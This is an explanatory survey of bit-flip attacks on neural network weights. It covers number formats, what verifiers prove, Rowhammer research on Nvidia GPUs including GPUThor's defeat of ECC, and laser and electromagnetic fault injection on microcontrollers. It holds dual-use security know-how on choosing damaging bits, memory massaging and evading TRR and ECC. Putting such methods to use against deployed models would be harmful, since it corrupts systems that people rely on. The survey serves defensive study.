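# Bit-flip and fault-injection attacks on the weights of deployed neural networks

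## How weights are stored and what a verifier proves about them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they are meant to stay fixed afterwards. A computer that runs the network stores them in memory as bits. A bit in memory can change without anyone writing to it, because charge leaks from a cell, a particle strikes the chip, or someone causes the error deliberately. In a bit-flip attack, the attacker deliberately changes a few selected bits in the weights to change what the network does, without altering the training data, the input or the file on disk.

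Engineers test a network, and sometimes prove properties of it, using the stored model, which is the file that holds its weights. The network answers queries using the running model, which is the weights in memory during an inference (one pass from input to output). The two models normally match. When they don't, how much can go wrong depends on how the weights are encoded as bits and on what a proof about the network covers.

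### Layers and weights

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) writes the output of a layer as σ(Wz + b), where z is the vector from the previous layer, W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of constants called biases, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. σ is commonly the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

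Each weight multiplies one incoming value. If a fault changes a weight by d, the sum it feeds changes by d times that value. The same fault can therefore be harmless on an input that makes that value zero and cause a serious error on another.

### One flipped bit in floating point

Training usually produces weights in 32-bit floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign s, eight bits hold an exponent e, and 23 hold a fraction m, the mantissa. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, write the value as

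(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × 1.m

The weight 0.078125 is 1.25 × 2^−4, and its exponent field contains 123, or 01111011 in binary. Flipping the leading bit of that field changes it to 251, so the weight becomes 1.25 × 2^124, about 2.7 × 10^37. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) gives the same example with a number twice as large, 0.15625, which becomes 1.25 × 2^125.

Most trained weights are smaller than 2 in magnitude, and every such weight has a 0 in its leading exponent bit. Flipping that bit therefore nearly always increases the weight's magnitude, typically by a factor of 2^128. If the original magnitude was between 1 and 2, the result no longer fits the format and becomes infinity or the special code for "not a number".

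Flipping any of the other bits of 0.078125 changes it much less. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.078125, flipping the lowest exponent bit halves the weight, and flipping the leading mantissa bit makes it 0.109375. Flipping the last mantissa bit changes it by less than a hundred-millionth. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule for the exponent: a flip in place j, counting from zero, multiplies or divides the weight by 2^(2^j). This factor is squared with each higher place, so the leading exponent bit has by far the largest effect.

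Hong and colleagues flipped every bit of every parameter in eight small networks that read handwritten digits, and the flips that lowered a network's accuracy by more than a tenth were mainly in exponent bits. *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* (2024) derives its search rule for the leading exponent bit first, since earlier work had most often found the largest drop in accuracy there. Larger models do not seem to be much more resistant. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), flipping a single chosen exponent bit reduced each of three reasoning language models to 0% accuracy. One such flip left one non-finite number in the whole model, in a component that handled about 4% of the tokens.

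### Quantization and the step size

A quantized network stores each weight as a small integer and multiplies it by a step size before use, which limits the damage a bit flip can do. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a symmetric scheme. With Q bits per weight, a layer's step size is the largest absolute value among its weights and biases, divided by 2^(Q−1) − 1, and each weight is rounded to the nearest whole number of steps. Other schemes also subtract an integer offset, the zero-point, before multiplying.

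The integers are stored in memory in two's complement. The leading bit counts for −2^(Q−1) and the remaining bits count for positive powers of two. In 8 bits, 85 is 01010101. Flipping the leading (sign) bit changes the value to −128 + 85 = −43, which is Zhang and colleagues' opening example. Flipping one of the other seven bits instead gives 84, 87, 81, 93, 69, 117 or 21.

A single bit flip can therefore move an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps. Under the symmetric scheme, the largest weight or bias in the layer has a magnitude of 127 steps, so one flip can shift a weight by only slightly more than that. With 4 bits, the largest shift is 8 steps and the largest magnitude is 7. Floating point has no comparable limit, as the table shows by comparing flips in a weight of 0.078125 in the two floating-point formats with flips in any weight in the two integer formats.

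| Format | Bits | Smallest change from one flip | Result of the worst flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 1 sign, 8 exponent, 23 mantissa | about 7 × 10^−9 | about 2.7 × 10^37 |
| 16-bit float | 1 sign, 5 exponent, 10 mantissa | about 6 × 10^−5 | 5,120 |
| 8-bit integer | two's complement, −128 to 127 | 1 step | a shift of 128 steps |
| 4-bit integer | two's complement, −8 to 7 | 1 step | a shift of 8 steps |

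Fewer bits are not always safer, although Bacellar and colleagues list lower precision among the things that favour resilience. Their calculation lets every bit flip independently with probability p. For B-bit integer weights and an input vector x, the error in a unit's sum then has variance p(1 − p) × (4^B − 1)/3 × ‖x‖², and there is a further bias term of order p². This variance is in integer units, and it shrinks fast as B falls. Converting it to the scale of the real weights multiplies it by the square of the step size, which is larger at 4 bits than at 8 if both cover the same range. For a layer whose largest weight is 1, the factor multiplying p(1 − p)‖x‖² is then about 1.35 at 8 bits and 1.73 at 4, so the advantage of 4 bits disappears. These formulas appear to give solid support for choosing integers over floating point, but not for choosing 4 bits over 8. Breier and colleagues, who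 injected faults into real memory chips, also found the best trade-off between accuracy and resilience at 8 bits.

Quantization adds a new weak spot because the step size must be stored along with the weights. Bacellar and colleagues treat the step size as a floating-point number shared by a whole layer, so a flip in its exponent rescales every weight in that layer. A random fault will rarely hit the shared numbers, because in a layer with a million 8-bit weights, a 32-bit step size and an 8-bit zero-point, only about 5 bits in a million belong to the step size and zero-point. Their small share offers less protection against an attacker who chooses which bit to flip.

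### A network small enough to check by hand

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units, two outputs and no biases, at 4 bits per weight. The largest hidden weight is 0.7 in magnitude, so the hidden step is 0.7/7 = 0.1. The largest output weight is 1, so the output step is 1/7.

| Weight | Before quantization | Stored integer | Bits | Value in use |
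|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to hidden 1 | −0.7 | −7 | 1001 | −0.7 |
| Input 2 to hidden 1 | −0.3 | −3 | 1101 | −0.3 |
| Input 1 to hidden 2 | 0.3 | 3 | 0011 | 0.3 |
| Input 2 to hidden 2 | 0.7 | 7 | 0111 | 0.7 |
| Hidden 1 to output 1 | −1 | −7 | 1001 | −1 |
| Hidden 2 to output 1 | 0 | 0 | 0000 | 0 |
| Hidden 1 to output 2 | 0.8 | 6 | 0110 | 6/7 |
| Hidden 2 to output 2 | −0.2 | −1 | 1111 | −1/7 |

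At the input (1, 1) the hidden sums are −0.7 − 0.3 = −1 and 0.3 + 0.7 = 1. ReLU turns the first into 0, so the hidden values are (0, 1). The outputs are (0, −1/7), so the network predicts class 1.

Before quantization, the second output would have been −0.2. Rounding has already changed the function slightly, so anything proved about the original network must be proved again for the quantized one.

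### What a verifier proves

Running the network on (1, 1) shows its output for that input only. Formal verification covers a set of inputs, usually an infinite one. The user states a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output, and the verifier tries to prove that every input satisfying the precondition gives an output satisfying the postcondition. A typical property is robustness, which means that all inputs close to a given one receive the same class. A single counterexample is enough to refute a property. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example of the function f(x) = x, with the precondition that x lies within 0.1 of 1 and the postcondition that the output is at least 1. The input 0.99 is a counterexample because it satisfies the precondition but gives an output below 1.

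For the small network, the precondition is that both inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and the postcondition is that class 1 scores higher than class 2. The first hidden sum, −0.7 times one input minus 0.3 times the other, lies between −1.1 and −0.9, so ReLU makes it 0. The second hidden sum lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. The first output is therefore 0, and the second is −1/7 times a number between 0.9 and 1.1, which is negative. This proves that class 1 scores higher than class 2 for every input that meets the precondition.

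The technique, interval arithmetic, passes a lower and an upper bound through the network one layer at a time. The resulting bounds can be too loose to prove a property that is true. Suppose two hidden units both compute ReLU(x) and the output is their difference. For x between 0 and 1, the output is always 0. But interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, so it only places the output between −1 and 1 and cannot confirm that it stays below 0.5.

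A verifier is sound if it never approves a false property, and complete if it always proves or disproves the property, given enough time. Interval arithmetic is sound, since its bounds always contain the true output (provided the arithmetic rounds outwards), but it is incomplete. One remedy is to split the problem into smaller ones. Cutting the range of x into four equal pieces shrinks the bounds on each piece to −0.25 and 0.25, which proves the property. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses interval arithmetic as its introductory example of an incomplete method, and this kind of splitting, known as branch and bound, as its example of a complete one. Its definition of completeness requires a proof or a counterexample in finite time, but that time can be so long that in practice a complete verifier can also run out of time and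 return no answer.

Users rely on a verifier's soundness, so the field's annual competition penalizes wrong answers heavily. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a correct answer earned 10 points, a timeout earned none and a wrong answer lost 150.

The same competition specifies the two files a verifier reads, one containing the network in the ONNX exchange format and the other containing the property in the VNN-LIB language. *TorchLean* (2026) notes that most verifiers work from such exported files and interpret the network's operations outside the framework that trained it. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues write the verified function as f\* to distinguish this exported translation from the original f. The meaning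 of the network file is also not fully specified, because ONNX has no formal semantics. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) gives the property language a formal semantics but has to work around the lack of one for ONNX.

### From the file to the machine

People want verification for the network that is going to act, so they need a step from the file to the machine. Written out, the argument is short:

1. The stored model satisfies the property.
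2. The running model equals the stored model.
3. So the running model satisfies the property.

The reasoning is valid, and a sound verifier establishes the first premise. People usually just assume the second, which can be false even when every weight is intact. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier that correctly bounds the ideal, full-precision network may still fail to bound the deployed one, because hardware rounds its results and adds numbers in varying orders.

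Faults violate the second premise more directly, by changing the weights. The best-known way for an attacker to cause them is Rowhammer, in which repeated accesses to some rows of a memory chip flip bits in neighbouring rows. In the small network, the last weight in the table is stored as 1111. Flipping one of its four bits gives the integer 7, −5, −3 or −2. With any of the last three, the second output stays negative across the square, so the network still predicts class 1 there. Flipping the sign bit gives 7, which changes the weight from −1/7 to 1. The outputs at (1, 1) become (0, 1), and the second output lies between 0.9 and 1.1 across the square, so the network predicts class 2 on every input for which the proof had established class 1.

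## Rowhammer: bit flips caused by accesses to neighbouring memory rows

On many memory chips, a program can cause a flip like the one that defeated the proof for the small network without writing to the weight, by reading other data stored close by tens of thousands of times within a few hundredths of a second. Yoongu Kim and colleagues described this effect, now known as Rowhammer, in the 2014 paper *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*. They produced errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, and the most sensitive cells flipped after about 139,000 accesses to a neighbouring row. For a decade, researchers studied Rowhammer mainly in the memory of ordinary processors (CPUs). In 2025, a team at the University of Toronto showed it on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large neural networks.

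### Cells, rows and refresh

Nearly every computer and graphics card uses DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) as its main memory. Each DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge on a tiny capacitor, which is connected to a transistor. The cells are arranged in a grid, and a wire called the wordline turns on all the transistors in one row at once. The charge in that row then passes to a set of amplifiers called the row buffer, which reads the bits and restores the charge.

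The memory controller must activate the whole row in this way to fetch even one byte. A bank is a set of rows that share one buffer, so the controller must close that row before it can open another in the same bank. The Nvidia RTX A6000 is a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 graphics memory. Each of its memory chips has 16 banks, and each row holds one or two kilobytes (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025, *GPUHammer*). A two-kilobyte row can hold 1,024 16-bit weights.

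Capacitors leak, so the controller has to refresh every row before its charge fades. In GDDR6, it issues a refresh command about every 1.9 microseconds, and each command refreshes a few rows. The specification allows at most 32 milliseconds between two refreshes of the same row. Lin and colleagues measured an interval of about 22 milliseconds on the A6000.

Each activation raises and then lowers the voltage on a row's wordline. Kim and colleagues traced the errors to this toggling, which couples electrically into the adjacent rows and makes their cells leak charge faster. One activation has no noticeable effect, but many thousands between two refreshes can drain a weak cell so far that the sense amplifier reads the opposite bit. The next refresh then makes the error permanent because it restores whatever value it reads. Researchers call the repeatedly activated row the aggressor and its neighbour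 the victim. The aggressor keeps its own data because every activation also recharges its cells.

The number of activations needed for a first flip has fallen as manufacturers packed cells closer together. Lin and colleagues list about 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, the low-power memory in phones, compared with 139,000 for the DDR3 modules of 2014. They measured about 12,000 for GDDR6. An A6000 bank needs roughly 45 nanoseconds between activations, which allows nearly 500,000 in a 22-millisecond window. This is about forty times the GDDR6 threshold, so an attacker could easily reach it on an unprotected chip.

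### What the attacker controls and what the chip dictates

The attacker must run a program on the machine that holds the model. Lin and colleagues assume for GPUHammer that this program has ordinary user rights on a GPU that several cloud customers take turns using. The attacker needs neither physical access nor an administrator's password. The hammering must reach the DRAM chip itself rather than a cached copy of the data, and the attacker's rows must lie next to the victim's in the same bank.

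The attacker cannot choose which memory cells are weak, because that depends on small manufacturing differences, but the same cells tend to flip repeatedly. The attacker therefore starts by finding weak cells rather than by choosing weights to change. They first hammer memory that belongs to their own program and record where bits flip. They then release memory containing a weak cell and get the system to place the victim's data there, which security researchers call memory massaging.

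A vulnerable cell also usually flips in only one direction. Depending on the chip's design, a charged cell represents 1 in some rows and 0 in others. Hammering mostly drains charge, so it usually flips bits from 1 to 0 in the first kind of row and from 0 to 1 in the second. If a weak cell already stores the value it would flip to, hammering does not change it.

These limits matter a good deal for attacks on weights. The increase described in the previous section requires a cell that flips from 0 to 1 and holds a weight's leading exponent bit, which is only one of the sixteen bits in a 16-bit weight. The attacker has some control over which weight lands on the weak cell but little over which of its bits does, because programs store numbers at regular intervals. DeepHammer, a 2020 attack on networks held in CPU memory, included this restriction in its search for damaging bits. With only a handful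 of flips available, an attacker may find none that fits, which is one reason the flip counts in the experiments below matter.

### Target row refresh

Since DDR4, memory makers have built a defence called target row refresh (TRR) into their chips. A small circuit tracks rows with many activations and refreshes their neighbours early, restoring lost charge before bits flip. A perfect tracker would prevent all Rowhammer flips.

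Real trackers can hold only a few rows and sample activity only at certain moments. Lin and colleagues describe how attackers on CPU memory exploited both limits. The TRRespass attack hammered more rows at once than the tracker could hold, so some aggressors went undetected. Blacksmith also used timing. It activated the real aggressors far more often than the decoys that filled the tracker, and caused up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte of DDR4. Zenhammer extended similar methods to some DDR5 memory.

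Each activation of a decoy row leaves one fewer for the aggressor row, so TRR makes an attack harder even where it fails to stop it. This largely explains the low bit-flip counts in the first GPU experiments.

Two newer designs try to prevent these bit flips. Refresh management gives the chip extra time for protective refreshes when a bank has been busy. Per-row activation counting keeps a count for every row, so accesses to decoy rows cannot prevent an aggressor row from being detected. JEDEC, the industry's standards body, has adopted both, but in 2025 Lin and colleagues knew of no commercial system that used either. Sims notes in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that the DDR5 and GDDR6 standards both include refresh management, but that studies had found no DDR5 CPU memory controllers that implement it.

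### How error correction works, and how it fails

Error-correcting code (ECC) can repair flipped bits when memory is read, but it doesn't prevent the flips. The memory stores extra check bits with every word of data. The common kind, SECDED (single-error correction, double-error detection), corrects one wrong bit per word and detects two.

The last weight of the small network, stored as 1111, is short enough to work through. Four data bits need four check bits:

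- Check bit 1 makes the number of 1s even among itself and data bits 1, 2 and 4.
- Check bit 2 does the same for itself and data bits 1, 3 and 4.
- Check bit 3 does the same for itself and data bits 2, 3 and 4.
- Check bit 4 makes the number of 1s even across all eight bits.

For 1111, all four check bits are 1. On every read, the controller repeats the four counts and responds according to which ones fail. In the table, data bit 1 is the sign bit.

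| Bits that flipped | Counts that fail | Controller's response | Weight returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data bit 1 | 1, 2 and 4 | flips data bit 1 back | 1111, or −1 (correct) |
| Data bit 1, check bit 1 | 2 | reports an uncorrectable error | none |
| Data bit 1, check bits 1 and 2 | 4 | flips check bit 4 | 0111, or 7 (wrong) |

If one bit is wrong, count 4 always fails, and the other three counts locate the error. If two bits are wrong, count 4 passes but at least one other count fails, so the controller detects an error but cannot locate it.

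The last row is the dangerous case. The flipped sign bit would make counts 1 and 2 fail, but the flipped check bits cancel both failures. Only count 4 fails, as it would if check bit 4 alone were wrong. The controller therefore flips that bit, logs a corrected error and returns 0111, which is the integer 7, the value that invalidated the small network's proof.

Three bit flips can defeat a SECDED code because its valid words are only guaranteed to differ in four bits. After one flip, the original is still the closest valid word. Two flips can leave the word midway between valid words. Three can leave it one bit away from a different valid word, and the correction then flips that last bit. Longer codes detect some triple errors but miss many others.

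Nvidia's workstation cards can run with error-correcting code (ECC) switched on or off. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier analysis suggests the cards store two check bytes for every 32 bytes of data, and the paper assumes one check byte per 16-byte word. A strict SECDED code needs nine check bits for 128 data bits, one more than a byte holds, so the real layout probably differs in some detail. According to the paper, ECC reduces the A6000's speed by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of its memory. This gives users a reason to leave it off, and some cloud providers let their customers do so.

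### GPUHammer: one flip, five ruined classifiers

GPUs seemed harder to attack than CPUs because their memory accesses take about four times as long, their refresh window is shorter, and Nvidia does not disclose how addresses map to banks and rows or how the memory's Rowhammer defences work. GPUHammer inferred the mapping from small differences in access time and made up for the slow accesses by running many threads in parallel, which raised the hammering rate about fivefold.

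Hammering four banks of an A6000 GPU with ECC off produced eight flips, at least one in each bank and all in different rows. That is very few, but some hit the leading exponent bit of a 16-bit weight.

The team then placed the weights of five well-known image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3), one after another, on a suitable weak cell. All five classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. One flip lowered each network's accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points, to below 1%. In the example the team highlights, accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%, the same as random guessing.

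This experiment is the most important one for neural networks because it covers every step from hammering to wrong predictions on a real card. However, the attacker shared the GPU with the victim, ECC was off, and the damage was obvious to anyone watching the predictions. All the flips came from one model of card. An RTX 3080, which the team's page lists among GDDR6 cards, showed none, and neither did an A100, a data-centre card with a different kind of memory. The team suggests chip supplier, individual variation and temperature as possible reasons. GPU memory is soldered to the board, so testing many chips means buying many cards.

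All eight flips were single-bit errors, which ECC corrects. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that Nvidia responded in July 2025 by advising owners of its workstation and data-centre GPUs, from the Volta generation to Blackwell, to make sure system-level ECC was on. AMD's *GPUHammer* bulletin also directs owners of AMD GDDR6 cards to the ECC feature.

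### Three attacks in the spring of 2026

In spring 2026, three groups disclosed GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, which all corrupt page tables instead. A page table translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations, and so determines which memory the program can reach. One flipped bit in an entry can redirect it to memory that belongs to someone else. If the redirected entry points to another page table, the attacker can rewrite that table at will, and so read or change anything in the GPU's memory without further flips.

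GDDRHammer, from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and Georgia Tech, hammered a victim row from both sides and produced well over ten times as many bit flips per bank as GPUHammer. TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* gives an average of 129 flips per bank on what it calls the RTX 6000, 64 times the GPUHammer figure. The GPUThor paper gives 94.8 per bank on an A6000, citing the original GDDRHammer paper. From the GPU, the attack reached the host computer's memory and thereby took control of the whole machine.

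GeForge is usually reported to have caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000. Some secondary pages confuse these results with others. For example, devtake's *GPUHammer grew up* credits the 1,171 flips to GPUHammer, which found eight, all on an A6000. GeForge describes its hammering as non-uniform, like Blacksmith's. The GPUThor team doubts that it worked that way in practice, because it yielded only 2.2 flips per bank on the A6000, barely more than GPUHammer's 2.0. The team thinks the GPU probably merged many of the repeated accesses before they reached the memory.

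GDDRHammer and GeForge took over the host only with the IOMMU switched off. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that restricts which parts of the host's memory a device such as a GPU can reach. GPUBreach, from the Toronto group, did so with it on. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* (2026) reports that the attack also relied on a flaw in Nvidia's driver, which the team confirmed on other GPUs and driver versions. GPUBreach produced just 5.6 flips per bank, but one well-placed flip in a page table helps an attacker more than hundreds in ordinary data, so the number of flips is a poor measure of how far an attacker can get.

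Reports differ on how much ECC helped at this stage. Sims wrote that it could only slow such attacks down. GPUThor says that ECC was enough to stop all four attacks up to then, although stressing ECC's weaknesses would have helped its case. Calculations based on how rarely bits flipped support GPUThor's claim.

### GPUThor: enough flips to overwhelm ECC

In GPUThor, Lin and colleagues investigated why GPU attacks produced far fewer flips than CPU attacks. They found that earlier GPU attacks had activated aggressors and decoys about equally often. Each aggressor therefore received about one or two activations per refresh interval, and one per interval gives about 17,000 in a 32-millisecond window. The threshold was about 12,000, so only the weakest cells flipped.

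The researchers worked out when the GPU merges repeated accesses to a row and how to keep those accesses separate. They also found that TRR on these cards acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, not in every interval as earlier work had assumed, so intense hammering meets no response for long stretches. These two findings allowed them to reach about 110,000 aggressor activations per refresh window, 6.6 times the earlier intensity (CyberInsider, 2026).

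The team tested four banks on each of four Nvidia Ampere workstation cards. They hammered each bank for 24 hours, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). The table compares their results, all obtained with ECC off, with figures the paper takes from earlier work.

| Attack | Card | Flips per bank | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 2.0 | 16 |
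| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 2.2 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 5.6 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 94.8 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 14,311 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 23,597 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 4,689 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 4,548 | 72,768 |

Hammering 6.6 times as intensely as GPUHammer produced about 7,000 times as many bit flips on the A6000. Most cells evidently need more intense hammering to flip than the weakest ones do, so raising the intensity flips far more of them.

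ECC fails when two or more flips fall in the same word. This quickly becomes likely as flips accumulate, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips. The figures in the table imply that a bank on the A5000 holds 64 megabytes, or about 4.2 million words of 16 bytes. If 23,597 flips fell on those words at random, about 66 pairs would share a word, or about 265 over four banks. The team counted 306 double flips on that card, so chance accounts for most of them. The same calculation for GPUHammer's two flips per bank gives less than one such pair per million banks. ECC stopped the earlier attacks because they caused far fewer flips than GPUThor.

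Across all four cards, the campaigns produced 387 words with two flipped bits, which ECC could detect but not correct, and two words with three, both on the A5000. The team ran these tests with ECC off and worked out afterwards how ECC would have handled the flips, but several news accounts, including The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) and TecnoAndroid's *GPUThor, l'attacco che aggira l'ECC delle GPU NVIDIA*, present the counts as results with ECC on.

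### What happened with ECC switched on

Of the four cards, the team owned only the A6000. The other three were in the cloud, and the provider did not offer a way to enable ECC. Every direct result with ECC on therefore comes from the A6000. The Next Web wrongly reports that the attack gained root access (full administrator control of the host) on all four cards with ECC on.

The evidence is strongest for crashes. When an Ampere card detects an uncorrectable error, it stops every program it is running and stays unusable until it is reset. The GPUThor paper reports an average of one uncorrectable error per hour on the A6000 and estimates one every 20 minutes for the A5000. The Hacker News reports a lower rate for the A6000: 11 in a day of hammering one bank, or about one every two hours. After each error, the card also replaces the affected row with a spare. After nine errors in one bank, it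 flags itself as defective, which would take less than a day even at the lower rate. An attacker who only wants to put a shared GPU out of service can apparently do so whether or not ECC is on.

Accounts conflict on whether the researchers demonstrated root access. Enoch Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, writes that they claimed arbitrary code execution was possible with ECC on but did not demonstrate it. The paper, however, lists privilege escalation on an ECC-protected GPU among its demonstrated results. OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium whose security bulletin summarizes Nvidia's August notice, also describes root-level escalation as demonstrated. The Hacker News adds that the team reused earlier exploit code for this step.

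The paper offers two explanations of how corrupted data can get past ECC. Three flips in a word can produce a false correction, as in the worked example. Two flips are detected as an error, but the card takes about 10 milliseconds to shut down, and in that time the attacker's program can use the corrupted page-table entry. The second explanation matters more in practice because double flips are much more common than triple ones. Root access with ECC on is best treated as a result that only its discoverers have shown, on one model of card. Their paper is due at the ACM CCS conference in The Hague in mid-November 2026. The Next Web reports that they will release the code on 15 November, after which other groups can try to repeat the result.

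There is much less evidence of attacks on model weights. GPUHammer showed that bit flips can destroy a model's accuracy with ECC off. For cards with ECC on, the contributions listed in the GPUThor paper are denial of service and privilege escalation, not altered weights. The Hacker News reports one silent corruption on the same day as 11 uncorrectable errors, so some wrong data did go undetected. The Next Web warns that on a card serving a model, such a corruption could leave a wrong weight that nobody will find.

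Three bit flips in one word can cause a false correction, but turning this into a controlled attack on a chosen weight looks difficult. The attacker would need a word with three weak cells that all flip in the right directions, and the card would probably crash several times before the right error occurred. The error might also leave a faint trace, since the controller would normally count a false correction as a corrected error. An attacker with root access could more easily overwrite the weights directly.

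### Nvidia's revised guidance

According to OSG's summary of the August 2026 notice, Nvidia no longer presents ECC alone as a complete mitigation and recommends combining system-level ECC with IOMMU isolation. A driver update cannot fully fix the problem because the weakness is in the memory chips. Administrators should watch for corrected and uncorrected errors, unexpected resets and retired rows, and should reconsider which users share a GPU. For higher assurance, Nvidia recommends its data-centre products.

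Nvidia holds that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route from GPU to host, which is hard to reconcile with the GPUThor paper's assumption that the IOMMU is already on. The driver may be part of the explanation, since GPUBreach needed a software flaw to get past the IOMMU, and repairing the driver could close that path without preventing any bit flips. The IOMMU protects the host's memory but not weights in the GPU's own memory, which an attacker can corrupt without reaching the host.

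Separating customers would help more there. The researchers advise against sharing one physical GPU between parties who do not trust each other and, according to The Hacker News, also recommend restricting untrusted GPU programs. A Rowhammer attacker must first be able to run code on the GPU, and an owner can prevent this by running only trusted code on an unshared card.

### Data-centre cards and high-bandwidth memory

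The Toronto team has reported flips only on GPUs that use GDDR6. The largest models mostly run on data-centre cards with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks DRAM chips on top of one another. According to CyberInsider, Nvidia said that the GPUThor patterns caused no flips on the HBM2e and GDDR6X devices tested. The Next Web reports that the researchers found none on HBM or GDDR7 either. Together with GPUHammer's negative result on the A100, these reports offer some reassurance.

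Nobody has reported a program that flips bits in the memory of an HBM-based GPU, but this does not show that HBM is immune. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests on HBM2 chips, using equipment that drives the memory directly, in which flips began at around 20,000 activations. That is higher than the 12,000 for GDDR6 but well below the 110,000 per window that GPUThor reached on other cards. GDDR6 also looked safe until someone worked out its timing. The GPUThor patterns exploit the timing of one defence in one family of GDDR6 chips, and a different defence in HBM could defeat them without being any stronger in principle.

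Newer cards such as the H100, with HBM3, and the RTX 5090, with GDDR7, also correct errors inside the memory chip. The GPUHammer team expected this to mask single flips but not necessarily multiple ones. According to TecnoAndroid, the GPUThor paper warns that the escalation remains feasible on the A100, which relies on SECDED-level ECC, that a repair feature in Nvidia's Blackwell generation slows the attack without stopping it, and that HBM3 and GDDR7 could be vulnerable if an attacker causes multiple flips in a word. All of these scenarios depend on causing bit flips, which the GPUHammer team tried and failed to do on an A100 in 2025.

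## Laser, voltage and electromagnetic faults, and faults with no attacker

Rowhammer works only on DRAM. Many small devices, such as sensors and cameras, keep a network's weights in flash memory, which holds data without power, or in SRAM, which stores each bit in a small loop of transistors. Someone who can get close to such a device can cause errors with light or a magnetic pulse, or by disturbing its power supply or clock. Researchers first used these methods to extract keys from cryptographic chips and later applied them to neural networks.

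### How each method causes an error

At each tick of a processor's clock, small storage elements called registers capture the results of the circuits that feed them, and those results must have settled by then. Lowering the supply voltage slows the circuits, so a register may capture a result before it has settled. Disturbing the clock so that a tick arrives too soon has the same effect. Both faults usually corrupt a value in transit or an instruction, and the processor may skip a corrupted instruction.

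*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) describes two clock attacks on softmax, the function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. Disturbing the clock made a microcontroller leave a loop after the first class, and the network then assigned every input to that class.

A laser frees electric charge in silicon, so current flows where it should not. In an SRAM cell, this can flip the stored bit in either direction, as *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) explains. The chip reads a flash cell by comparing its current with a reference, so the extra current makes a 0 read as a 1 without changing the stored bit. The light has to reach the silicon, so the attacker must first open the chip's package. *SoK* (2025) notes that the first laser fault injection, in 2002, used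 a $30 second-hand flashgun and an $8 laser pointer, but those faults were random. Precise faults require laboratory equipment.

For an electromagnetic fault, the attacker holds a small coil just above the chip and sends a brief pulse of current through it. By Faraday's law, the voltage induced in a loop of the chip's wiring is

E = −dΦ/dt

where Φ is the magnetic flux through the loop. A very short pulse changes the flux fast enough to disturb transistors and data lines. The result can be a flipped bit in a register, a flipped bit in memory or a wrong instruction. The pulse also works through a closed package.

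### Faults that last and faults that pass

A lasting fault changes something that later inferences reuse, such as a weight in SRAM, and remains until the device reloads the model. A passing fault changes a value that the processor uses once, so the next inference is correct. Running the same input twice is a simple way to tell them apart.

The laser fault in flash complicates the argument from the file to the machine, because the processor computes with a different weight even though every weight in memory still matches the file. In the small network, this laser cannot cause the flip that defeated the proof earlier, because that flip turned a 1 into a 0. But the weight from the second hidden unit to the first output has the bits 0000. If its sign bit reads as 1, the processor receives 1000, the integer −8, and uses a weight of −8/7. At (1, 1) the outputs become (−8/7, −1/7), so the network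 predicts class 2, as it does on every other input that the proof covered. The prediction is right again as soon as the laser stops.

### Laser faults on two microcontrollers

In *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023) used a laser to cause this kind of fault on an ARM Cortex-M3, a common 32-bit microcontroller. Each row of its flash memory held four 8-bit weights. A beam in a fixed position affected the same bit of the weight at the same position in every row, so it could reach only a quarter of the weights. The team targeted specific weights within that quarter by firing the laser only when the processor read a weight that a simulation had ranked as sensitive.

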